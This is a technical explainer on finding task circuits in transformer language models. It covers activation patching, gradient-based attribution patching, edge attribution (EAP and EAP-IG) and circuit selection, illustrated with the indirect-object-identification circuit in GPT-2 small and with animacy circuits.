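# Finding the Circuit Behind a Model's Task by Attribution, and What Better Attribution Shows About Each Component

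## What is a task circuit, and how is a component's effect measured?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Researchers often work on one task at a time. They pick something narrow that a language model does reliably, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and look for the small set of internal components and connections that carries it out. This set is the task's *circuit*. One way to find it is to use attribution methods, which give each component or connection a score estimating how much the task depends on it, and then build the circuit from those with the highest scores. The scores estimate the result of an experiment in which a researcher changes one component inside the running model and measures how much the answer changes.

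### A transformer as a graph

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it produces a raw score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

A transformer keeps a vector called the *residual stream* at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from this sum and adds its output to it. Every later component can read what a component adds, unless a component in between cancels it.

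Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. An *attention head* moves information from one position to another. It computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at each position. It then takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of every position up to and including the current one, and a softmax turns these products into weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, passed through an output matrix. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head "attends" to, and the values determine what information it moves. An *MLP block* (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately, using a single hidden layer of neurons with a non-linear function.

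Before a component reads the stream, *layer normalization* subtracts the vector's mean, scales the vector to a standard size and applies a learned linear map. Because the scaling depends on the whole sum, a head's contribution has less effect when the rest of the stream is large. The stream is therefore not quite as additive as described above.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a component's input can be written as a list of earlier outputs, which makes it possible to draw the model as a graph. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) take the heads and MLP blocks as nodes and draw an edge from each node to every later node that reads its output. Edges can skip layers. A head in the first layer connects directly to a head in the tenth, since its output is still in the sum when the tenth layer reads it. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which this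 field usually studies, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP block each, or 156 components in total. It has 32,491 edges, partly because a head's query, key and value are separate inputs, and edges into each are counted separately.

Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists the options that earlier projects used, from whole attention heads and MLP blocks down to single neurons, with or without a separate node for each token position.

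A circuit is a subgraph that connects the inputs to the logits and accounts for the model's behavior on the task. Hanna and colleagues define it as the *minimal* subgraph that does so. But Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that researchers typically test whether a set of components is sufficient, without claiming that it is the smallest such set.

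### The prompt pair and the logit difference

The running example is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and generated their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random single-token names, places and objects.

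On a prompt like this, the model does a lot of computation that has nothing to do with picking the right name, such as recognizing that the text is English and that a name should come next. To exclude this computation, researchers pair the *clean* prompt with a *corrupted* one that differs only in the detail that decides the answer. Components that do the same thing on both prompts then drop out of the comparison.

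A component's measured effect can depend on which detail of the prompt is changed. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", so that no name repeats and the model finds "John" and "Mary" about equally likely. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replace it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Wang and colleagues use three unrelated names. If a head only detects that a name has occurred twice, switching to "Mary" barely changes its output, because a name still occurs twice. The head then scores near zero, even though the task may need it. Switching to "Sally" removes the repetition, so the head's effect can be measured. Heimersheim and Nanda advise making narrow changes while exploring, to identify what each component tracks, and broad ones when confirming a finished circuit.

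The pair also needs a measure of the answer. The usual one is the *logit difference*:

LD = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A logit difference of 3.0 means that the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John", since e³ ≈ 20. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, favored the right name over the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and gave the right name an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also uses IOI in GPT-2 small as its test case, but reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The most likely reason for the gap is that its scoring requires the right name to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, which is harder than being more probable than one wrong name.

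The logit difference between the two names has several advantages over the probability of "Mary" as a metric. A component that raises both names' logits equally has no effect on the difference, so the metric excludes components that only make the model more likely to output a name. The logits are also close to a linear function of the residual stream, apart from the last normalization, so each component's contribution adds to the difference in roughly the same way whatever the others do. Probabilities lack this property. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit raises the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Zhang and Nanda add that using probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

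The logit difference alone cannot distinguish general damage to the model from the loss of something specific to the task. General damage pushes all the model's predictions towards uniform, which also moves the difference towards zero. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately.

### Activation patching

*Activation patching* replaces a component's output in one run of the model with its output from the paired run, and measures the change in the answer. Take one attention head. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the head's output. Run it on the clean prompt and note the logit difference, say 3.0. Then run the clean prompt a second time, but when the computation reaches the chosen head, insert the saved output in place of the head's own and let everything after it recompute. Suppose the logit difference is now 1.8. The head's effect is

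effect = LD(clean run) − LD(clean run with the head's corrupted output) = 3.0 − 1.8 = 1.2

If the corrupted prompt on its own gives a logit difference of 0, the head accounts for 1.2 of the 3.0 gap, or 40%. Zhang and Nanda always divide by the gap, which makes results comparable across prompts.

The 1.2 includes both the head's direct effect on the logits and its indirect effect through later components that use its output. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues devised *path patching*, which freezes the other heads at their clean values and lets the change travel only along a chosen route, such as from the head straight to the logits.

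Zero ablation and mean ablation are cruder alternatives to patching. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, an arbitrary value that the rest of the network may never have received in training. Mean ablation replaces the output with an average over many prompts. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation for what they call knockouts, averaging over prompts with three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who but keeps, for example, the information that a name is in that position.

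The example above is *noising*, which puts corrupted values into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain the behavior. In *denoising*, the researcher inserts the head's clean output into the corrupted run and looks for recovery, which tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behavior. If the logit difference rises from 0 to 0.5, the denoising effect is 0.5. It need not equal the noising effect of 1.2. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) identifies the two quantities with the natural indirect effect and the pure indirect effect of causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how a cause acts through intermediate variables.

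Heimersheim and Nanda explain the asymmetry with two toy circuits, in which components A and B feed a third, C, and only C connects to the output. In the first, C needs both A and B. Noising any of the three breaks the behavior, so noising finds them all. Denoising A or B alone has no effect because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C. In the second circuit, C needs just one of the two. Noising A alone has no effect because B is still intact, but denoising either one restores the behavior, so denoising finds all three components. Real transformers contain both structures. A head that depends on an earlier one behaves like the first circuit, and redundant heads behave like the second.

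Neither direction establishes that a component is the mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that other pathways may be equally sufficient, and recommends running both directions as a practical step towards justifying the claim.

Unless stated otherwise, the rest of this report uses noising, which puts corrupted values into the clean run. A positive score means that the component supports the right answer.

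### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, working backwards from the logits. They looked for the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on towards the input. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The names in the table give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Acts at → attends to | Contribution |
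|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" → first "John" | Records at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" → first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" → "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" → second "John" | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
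| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" → "Mary" | Copies the name into the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" → "Mary" | Lowers the score of the name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" → varies by head | Takes over when the name movers fail |

The table lists the heads roughly in the order they act. Previous-token heads write information to the position after the first "John", and the induction heads read it through their keys. Induction and duplicate-token heads both write to the position of the second "John". The S-inhibition heads read that information through their values and move it to the end of the sentence, where it enters the name movers' queries. This suppresses attention to "John", so the name movers attend to "Mary" and copy her name.

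The evidence is strongest for the classes of heads nearest the output. Corrupting the direct path from any of the three name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) to the logits sharply lowers the logit difference. These heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. Wang and colleagues also tested whether they copy names in general. They passed a name's representation through a head's value and output matrices and checked whether the same name was among the top five predictions. It was in over 95% of cases for the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

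For the S-inhibition heads the question was what information they carry. Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from altered prompts that changed either the identity of the repeated name or the position of its first occurrence. The resulting logit differences fit a simple sum, with a mean error of 7% of the baseline:

LD ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 when the position signal is original and −1 when it points to the other name. T is defined the same way for the name's identity, with 0 for a random name. So the heads mostly pass on the position of the name to avoid, and to a lesser degree the name itself. With both signals inverted, the model scores "John" above "Mary" by about as much as it originally scored "Mary" above "John".

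The evidence is weaker for heads earlier in the circuit. Wang and colleagues say that, for lack of time, they skipped some of the checks that would confirm what the duplicate-token and induction heads compute. They also left the MLP blocks out of the analysis, although knocking out every MLP block after the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1. Knocking out all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. This compensation also distorts scores for single components. The 26 heads alone keep 87% of the model's logit difference, but the circuit is incomplete. A deliberate search found combinations of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model performing very differently.

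Patching heads one at a time would not have recovered the whole circuit. Zhang and Nanda patched each head of GPT-2 small individually, in the denoising direction, and counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. They used the logit difference as the metric and replaced the second "John" with "Mary" in the corrupted prompt. They detected both negative name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads, but only one of the three name movers. They concluded that recovering the whole circuit required both extensive manual inspection and path patching.

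The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, published in November 2022, is a historical reference case. The model was already orders of magnitude smaller than the best of its day, but the circuit is still used because it was worked out by hand, so researchers can compare the results of automatic methods with it. Agreement with it is useful evidence but not proof, because circuits found by humans are themselves imperfect, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

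### Effect and role

A component's *effect* is how much it changes the answer, and its *role* is the computation it performs. The two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, show why the distinction is needed. Their effect was clear by 2022. Corrupting their direct contribution to the logits raises the logit difference, so their scores are negative. Wang and colleagues could only speculate about their role, suggesting that the heads might make the model less confident and so limit the loss when it is wrong. A year later the measured effect was the same, but *Copy Suppression* (2023) gave a more definite account of the role, in which both heads lower the score of a token that earlier parts of the model already predict.

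A component's known role elsewhere may also not be its role in the circuit being studied. Induction heads were already known in 2022 to continue repeated text by raising the score of B after "A B … A". In the IOI circuit, their output instead gives the S-inhibition heads a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens.

Patching measures a component's effect, but evidence about its role came from other sources, such as attention patterns, the copying test and the altered prompts behind the formula above. Conmy and colleagues therefore treat explanation as a further step, after finding the subgraph.

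### The cost of exact measurement

Even where patching gives sound results, it takes a lot of compute. Exact patching needs one forward pass (one complete run of the model) for every component on every prompt, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues note. Testing the 156 components of GPT-2 small on 500 prompt pairs takes 78,000 patched runs, which is manageable for such a small model. Testing its 32,491 edges takes more than 16 million. Syed and colleagues left exact edge patching out of their IOI comparison on GPT-2 small because it required too much compute. Larger models have more edges to test, and each run takes more compute.

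Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It works back from the output towards the input, removing each edge in turn and leaving it out if the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold. ACDC has to run the model again for each edge it tests. Attribution patching avoids those runs by estimating the effects of all edges at once from a gradient, the rate at which the answer changes as a component's output changes.

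## How do attribution scores locate a circuit without testing every component?

ACDC, which removes edges one at a time from the output backwards, tests an edge by setting it to its value from the corrupted run. Conmy and colleagues measure the damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Let G be the full model, H the graph that remains at this stage, and H′ the same graph without the edge. ACDC removes the edge for good if

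KL(G, H′) − KL(G, H) < τ

A higher threshold τ usually leaves a smaller circuit.

ACDC compares H′ with H, so it tests each edge with all earlier removals still in place. It can therefore keep an edge that becomes important only after another is removed. But the result can also depend on the order of the tests, as it did in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments.

ACDC did well on Greater-Than, a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had identified all 68. But larger models have far more edges to test. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts over 79,000 in Gemma-2-2B and over 1.5 million in Llama-3.1-8B.

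### Replacing the patched run with a gradient

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, a 2023 write-up of a project begun at Anthropic, proposed estimating the result of every patch from a single gradient. Take one component and treat the logit difference as a function f of that component's output e, with the rest of the model computing as usual on the clean prompt. Exact noising measures f(e_clean) − f(e_corrupted). A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the function with its tangent at the clean value:

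f(e_corrupted) ≈ f(e_clean) + (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∇f(e_clean)

Rearranging this gives the component's attribution score:

effect ≈ (e_clean − e_corrupted) · ∇f(e_clean)

The gradient ∇f has one entry for each dimension of the output. Each entry is the rate at which the logit difference changes as that dimension changes and the others stay fixed. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products.

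Three passes through the model produce every value in the formula. Forward passes on the clean and corrupted prompts give each component's clean and corrupted outputs, and a backward pass from the clean run's logit difference gives the gradients. Backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output, so it computes the gradients at all the later components before it reaches the earliest one. Training uses the same procedure to get gradients for the model's weights, but here the researcher keeps the gradients for the activations. The same three passes are used for every component, so scoring more components adds only some multiplication.

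Nanda estimates that attribution patching on GPT-2 XL takes 30,000 times less compute than patching each attention head separately at each position. The model has 1,200 heads, so patching them individually on a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which is equivalent to about four forward passes. Nanda admits the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch whole layers first and split up only the ones that matter.

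The original version used denoising. It took the gradient on the corrupted run and estimated the effect of inserting clean values. Later methods mostly take the gradient on the clean run, as above. The arithmetic is the same, but the gradient can differ between the two runs, so the two versions can rank components differently.

Linear scores also add up, so an MLP block's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each token position. This works only for parts that act in parallel. The score of a head in layer 7 already includes its effect through the heads in layer 8, so adding the two layers' scores would count some of that effect twice.

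Nanda presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses, which are then checked by running real activation patching on the highest-scoring components. A wrongly low score is therefore worse than a wrongly high one, because patching can identify the false positives but is never run on the components with low scores.

### Scoring edges

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the estimate to connections. An edge from component u to component v carries u's output into v's input and nowhere else. Patching the edge therefore changes what v reads, while every other component still reads u's clean output. Since v's input is a sum, the patch shifts it by exactly the difference between u's two outputs. The gradient that matters is the one at v's input:

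score(u → v) = (clean output of u − corrupted output of u) · (gradient of the logit difference at v's input)

Suppose the vectors had two dimensions instead of GPT-2 small's 768. If u's output differs between the runs by (0.5, −1) and the gradient at v's input is (2, 0.5), the score is

0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 0.5 = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

Corrupting this edge should lower the logit difference by about 0.5. If the difference in output had been (0.5, −2), the score would have been 1 − 1 = 0. The output would have changed more, but in a direction that has no first-order effect on the answer.

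The calculation uses far fewer vectors than there are edges. GPT-2 small has 157 outputs, one from each of its 156 components and one from the token embedding. It has 445 inputs: three for each of the 144 heads, one for each MLP block, and one for the logits. Each edge score is the dot product of an output's vector and an input's vector, and there are 32,491 pairs in which the output comes before the input.

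Published versions of the formula can appear to have the opposite sign. Hanna and colleagues subtract the clean output from the corrupted one, but their loss is the negative of the metric, so the two sign changes cancel.

### The 2023 comparison with ACDC

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand: IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, and Docstring, in which a small transformer completes the documentation of a Python function. Treating the manual circuits as correct, they computed, for each circuit size, the share of the manual circuit's edges that a method found and the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

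EAP had the largest area on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. Averaged over the tasks, EAP did best and used a small fraction of the computation. On IOI, only six edges outside the manual circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

The result was surprising because EAP only approximates the measurement that ACDC makes exactly. When Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with exact patching on Docstring, they found an R² of just 0.27. But inaccurate scores can still sort edges into roughly the right groups, and the test measured only the grouping. They also ran ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept. On Docstring, this recovered the manual circuit better than EAP alone, so they recommended running EAP first, because it is faster, and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

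### From a list of scores to a circuit

After scoring, a method still has to build a connected graph from the scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition between circuit-finding methods and divides the work into scoring and selection. Selection involves several choices, and each can change which components are included in the circuit.

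Researchers first average the scores over many prompt pairs, since the scores from any single pair partly reflect its particular wording. In GPT-2 small, for example, a fixed bias raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", which is a third of the usual logit difference. Nanda recommends including each pair with the names swapped so that such biases cancel. Averaging can also cancel real effects. An edge that scores 0.4 on half the prompts and −0.4 on the rest averages zero, even though it affects the answer on every prompt.

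Next, the researcher ranks the edges by signed score or by magnitude. The edges from IOI's two negative name movers to the logits rank at the bottom by signed score and near the top by magnitude. Hanna and colleagues rank by magnitude. They point out that ranking by signed score would give a circuit that performs the task better but leaves out components that shape the model's behavior by working against the answer. The right choice depends on whether the researcher wants to find what helps the model succeed or to account for everything it does on the task.

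The simplest selection rule, which EAP originally used, takes the top n edges, but including some of them makes no difference. A component's output has no effect if none of its outgoing edges is in the circuit. If none of its incoming edges is, the component reads only corrupted values, as it would outside the circuit. Hanna and colleagues therefore delete such components with their edges, and repeat the deletion until none remain. On subject–verb agreement, this removed every edge from their EAP circuits of 100 and 200 edges.

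Hanna and colleagues avoid part of this waste by growing the circuit backwards from the logits. At each step, they consider the edges that feed components already in the circuit and add the one whose attribution score has the largest magnitude, along with its source component. Every component then has a path to the output, though some may still lack inputs. They found these circuits more faithful than top-n ones.

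This greedy search can still miss good edges. Suppose the edge from head A to head B scores 0.9, but B's edge to the logits scores 0.1. A top-n list is likely to include the 0.9 edge without the 0.1 edge, and pruning then deletes the 0.9 edge. The greedy search cannot add the 0.9 edge until it has added the 0.1 edge, and it may reach its edge limit first by adding edges that score 0.2.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, treat the selection as an integer linear program instead. A solver finds the set of at most k edges with the highest total score in which every component used has at least one incoming and one outgoing edge. It can evaluate A's edge and B's edge together. In early experiments, its circuits had much higher total scores than those from the greedy search but were only slightly more faithful. A better optimizer helps little when the scores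 are inaccurate. The method also becomes slow as the number of edges grows.

### Filtering unstable edges and balancing signs

Nikankin and colleagues also changed which edges enter the selection. They scored the edges on ten samples of the same task's data, using EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients at points between the two inputs. In GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of edges had a positive score on some samples and a negative score on others, as did 6.5% of edges in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. When the sign of an edge's score changes between samples, the score may be due to noise.

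Their filter uses bootstrapping. From a dataset of N prompt pairs, they draw N pairs with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and score every edge. They do this ten times and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each edge's ten scores. The 95% interval is

μ ± 1.96 × σ / √10

An edge stays if its whole interval lies beyond a set threshold in the direction of its sign. With a threshold of zero, an edge with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an interval from −0.011 to 0.051 and is removed. If the standard deviation were 0.02, the interval would run from 0.008 to 0.032 and the edge would stay. The interval narrows as the number of resamples grows, even though the data stay the same, so the number of resamples determines how strict the filter is as well as how precise. Nikankin and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 15 resamples and settled on 10.

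Their second change combines signed ranking with ranking by magnitude, because they found that ranking by magnitude alone could pick too many negative edges. They reserve a minimum share of the circuit for positive edges. For a circuit of 100 edges and a ratio of 0.6, they take the 60 edges with the highest positive scores, then fill the other 40 places with the remaining edges whose scores are largest in magnitude, positive or negative. The best ratio differed between models and tasks, so they had to tune it for each combination.

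### Choosing a size

The scores don't show where the circuit ends, so researchers usually build circuits of many sizes and measure the *faithfulness* of each, which is the share of the full model's task performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is given corrupted values. Hanna and colleagues tried sizes from 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 where necessary, aiming for at least 85% faithfulness with 1–2% of the edges. On their IOI prompts, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.80 on clean inputs and 0.03 on corrupted ones, so a circuit with 85% faithfulness has a mean logit difference of about 3.2.

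The 85% target is a convention. A stricter target would include more components, and a component just below the cutoff may score almost the same as one just above it. Sun avoids the cutoff for most purposes by keeping the full list of edge scores, which he calls a "soft circuit", and comparing the rankings directly.

### A complete example: animacy circuits

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, applied the whole procedure to four models: GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. Their task concerns animacy, the distinction between living agents and things. After the clean prompt, "The bridge was inspected by the", a model should predict a noun like "engineer". The corrupted prompt, "The bridge was flooded by the", changes only the verb, and the model should then predict a noun like "storm".

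The researchers generated 20,000 such pairs from word lists that GPT 5.4 proposed and they checked by hand. They used Llama 3.3 70B to screen out implausible sentences, then kept the 9,532 pairs in which the noun and the verb were single tokens for every model. Since no single noun is the right answer, their metric is the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things. A model succeeds on a pair if the metric is positive for the clean prompt and negative for the corrupted one. Each model succeeded on 45–50% of pairs, compared with 25% expected by chance. The researchers discarded the rest, so the circuits describe only how the models succeed.

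For each model, Punzo and colleagues used 500 of the successful pairs with a clear margin to find the circuit and the remaining successful pairs to evaluate it. They scored the edges with EAP-IG. Two components can be joined by several edges, such as one each into a head's query, key and value, so they added up the magnitudes of these edges' scores to get one score per connection. For example, two edges with scores of 0.3 and −0.3 give a connection score of 0.6, not zero. They then tested circuits of increasing size and kept the first to reach 85% faithfulness.

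| Model | Connections in the circuit | Faithfulness of the circuit | Faithfulness of the full model without the top 20 connections | The same without the most damaging other 20 tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 86% | 1.4% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 92% | 3.1% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 88% | 5.6% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 86% | 1.5% | 58% |

Punzo and colleagues describe Qwen's circuit as much the smallest because it contains 1.74% of the model's connections, while the others contain 7–13%. But it has more than twice as many connections as Gemma's, because Qwen's full graph has many more. Each circuit is also only the smallest of the tested sizes that met the target. Llama's overshot the target, reaching 92%, and a somewhat smaller circuit might have passed, since the larger test sizes were far apart.

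The checks support the ranking. Random circuits of the same size were 86 to 94 percentage points less faithful than the real ones. When the researchers repeated the search on three different samples of 500 pairs, the circuits shared at least 80% of their connections. The last two columns of the table show that corrupting the top 20 connections destroys the behavior, while corrupting any other set of 20 that they tried has a much smaller effect. This result is partly expected because the prompts differ only in the verb, and the highest-scoring connections include the one that carries the token embeddings into the first MLP block. Corrupting that connection changes the verb where the model first processes it.

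That block also has one of the highest component scores in every model, and MLP blocks generally rank above attention heads. However, a component's score is a sum over all its connections, and a block in the first layer has more terms to sum because it connects to everything after it.

The circuits generalized unevenly to new data. Punzo and colleagues took sentences from BLiMP, an established set of grammatical test pairs, and changed the expected answers from common nouns to names. The full models chose correctly 84–94% of the time on this version, but the circuits did so only 5–52% of the time. When only the sentences changed, three of the four circuits were still 70–95% accurate.

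### What the corrupted prompt and the metric do to the scores

In the EAP formula, the researcher's choice of corrupted prompt affects only the difference between the outputs, and the choice of metric affects only the gradient.

A component that gives the same output on both prompts scores exactly zero. One BLiMP pair contrasts "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" with "Amanda was respected by some picture". The sentences differ only in the last word, which the model has to predict, so the two prompts are identical and every component scores zero. Punzo and colleagues therefore had to write their own dataset.

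A less obvious case occurs in IOI, where the previous-token heads act at "went", before the second "John", the only word that Hanna and colleagues change. Because no position can attend to later ones, everything the model computes at "went" is the same in both runs, so attribution gives these heads no credit for what they do there. Exact patching with the same prompts would miss their contribution too. Prompts with three new names, like those Wang and colleagues used, also change the first "John", which makes the contribution measurable.

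The choice of replacement value also affects how well the circuit matches the model. In the competition results of Arad and colleagues, EAP circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small scored 0.03 when the attribution scores used values from paired prompts and 0.29 when they used averages, where 0 means a perfect match to the full model's behavior. The evaluation itself used paired prompts, which favors the paired-prompt scores. But in some tests by Conmy and colleagues, on two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, ACDC performed poorly with corrupted prompts and recovered the circuit perfectly when it patched with zeros.

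The choice of metric can change the ranking of all the components, because the gradient at each one is computed from the metric. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC recovered the IOI circuit less well with the logit difference than with KL divergence, but did well on Docstring with the task's own metric. Tasks with many right answers have no single pair of logits to compare, so for Greater-Than, Hanna and colleagues use the total probability of the right years minus that of the wrong ones. Punzo and colleagues tried average probabilities for animacy but preferred average logits, because the probabilities squeezed the scores into too narrow a range.

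Syed and colleagues point out that EAP cannot use KL divergence. The divergence compares the patched model with the unpatched one, so on the clean run it is zero, its lowest possible value. The gradient at that minimum is also zero, so every edge scores zero even though actually patching the edges would change the model's predictions. EAP-IG can use KL divergence because it also takes gradients at points away from the clean input.

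## Why does a gradient misjudge some components, and how can the error be found and corrected?

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch from how fast the answer changes as the component's output starts to move away from its clean value. The estimate is exact if that rate stays constant all the way to the corrupted output. In a transformer it usually doesn't, because later components are nonlinear.

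### Saturation and curvature

Suppose a component outputs a single number a, and let M(a) be the metric, such as the logit difference, with the rest of the model computing as usual. If a patch changes a by δ, attribution patching estimates the change in M as δ times the slope of M at the starting value of a.

The estimate misses the effect of a component that is *saturated*, meaning that a small change in its output no longer affects the metric. Suppose M(a) = min(a, 1), so the metric rises with a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat. The clean value of a is 2 and the corrupted value is 0. The slope at 2 is zero, so the estimated change is 0 × (−2) = 0, but the patch actually takes the metric from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The component supplies twice the signal the rest of the model can use, so the metric falls only when more than half of that signal is removed.

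*Curvature* causes a milder error. Suppose M(a) = a², and the patch moves a from 1 to 3. The slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, but the true change is 9 − 1 = 8. The estimate is too small because it uses only the starting slope, which grows from 2 to 6 along the way. If the patch instead moves a from 3 to 1, the estimate is −12 and the true change is −8. The same curve can therefore make a component look less or more important than it is, depending on where the patch starts.

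### Averaging the slope along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed *integrated gradients* in 2017 to score a model's inputs. The method replaces the single slope with the average slope between the two values. The average slope times the distance equals the exact change, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In the saturated example, the slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and zero between 1 and 2, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5 × (−2) = −1. In the curved example, the average slope between 1 and 3 is 4, so the estimate is 4 × 2 = 8.

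In practice, researchers approximate the average by measuring the slope at m evenly spaced points:

average slope ≈ (1/m) × sum over k = 1, …, m of ∇M(a_corrupted + (k/m)(a_clean − a_corrupted))

With five points, the slope in the saturated example is 1 at 0.4 and 0.8, and zero at 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The average slope is 0.4 and the estimate is −0.8. With 25 points, the estimate is −0.96. With one point, the formula takes the slope only at the clean value, as attribution patching does.

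Hanna and colleagues applied this idea to edges and called the result EAP-IG. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and save every component's output.
2. Mix the token embeddings of the two prompts in m different proportions. With m = 5, the first mixture is 20% clean and 80% corrupted, and the last is entirely clean. A mixture of "John" and "Sally" corresponds to no word, but the model can still process the vector.
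3. Run the model on each mixture, then run a backward pass to get the gradient at every component's input.
4. Average the m gradients at each input.
5. Score each edge with the EAP formula, using the average in place of the single gradient:

score(u → v) = (clean output of u − corrupted output of u) · (average gradient at v's input)

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used the same procedure to score whole components (attention heads, MLP blocks and single MLP neurons) in models of 2 to 4 billion parameters.

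The amount of computation grows with m but not with the number of edges. Hanna and colleagues tried values from 2 to 50 on three tasks. With m = 2, the circuits for Greater-Than were unfaithful, but every larger value gave similar, high faithfulness. They chose m = 5 to leave a margin. For ordinary integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend between 20 and 300 points to get within 5% of the true integral. Hanna and colleagues suggest that fewer are enough here because finding a faithful circuit may not require an accurate integral. Clean and corrupted prompts also differ by only a word or so and probably produce similar activations, whereas integrated gradients for images typically starts from a black picture.

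### Mixing inputs or mixing activations

EAP-IG mixes the inputs, so every component moves between its corrupted and clean values at the same time, whereas only *a* moved in the one-component examples above. This difference can change the score even when *m* is very large.

Suppose two components output a and b, and the metric is their product, M = a × b. Both outputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching a alone takes the metric from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. The metric's slope with respect to a is b. If only a moves, b stays at 1, so the average slope and the score are both 1, as in exact patching. Mixing the clean and corrupted inputs instead moves a and b together from 0 to 1, so the average slope is 0.5 and each component scores 0.5. The two scores add up to the full change in the metric.

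*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses the version that moves one component at a time and treats it as the most accurate estimate available, because it converges on the exact patching effect as the number of points grows. But it needs m forward and backward passes for every head, while EAP-IG needs m for the whole model. Zhang and Wang point out that EAP-IG measures something else, because its scores include interactions between components. Whether the exact effect of patching one component is the right target is a separate question.

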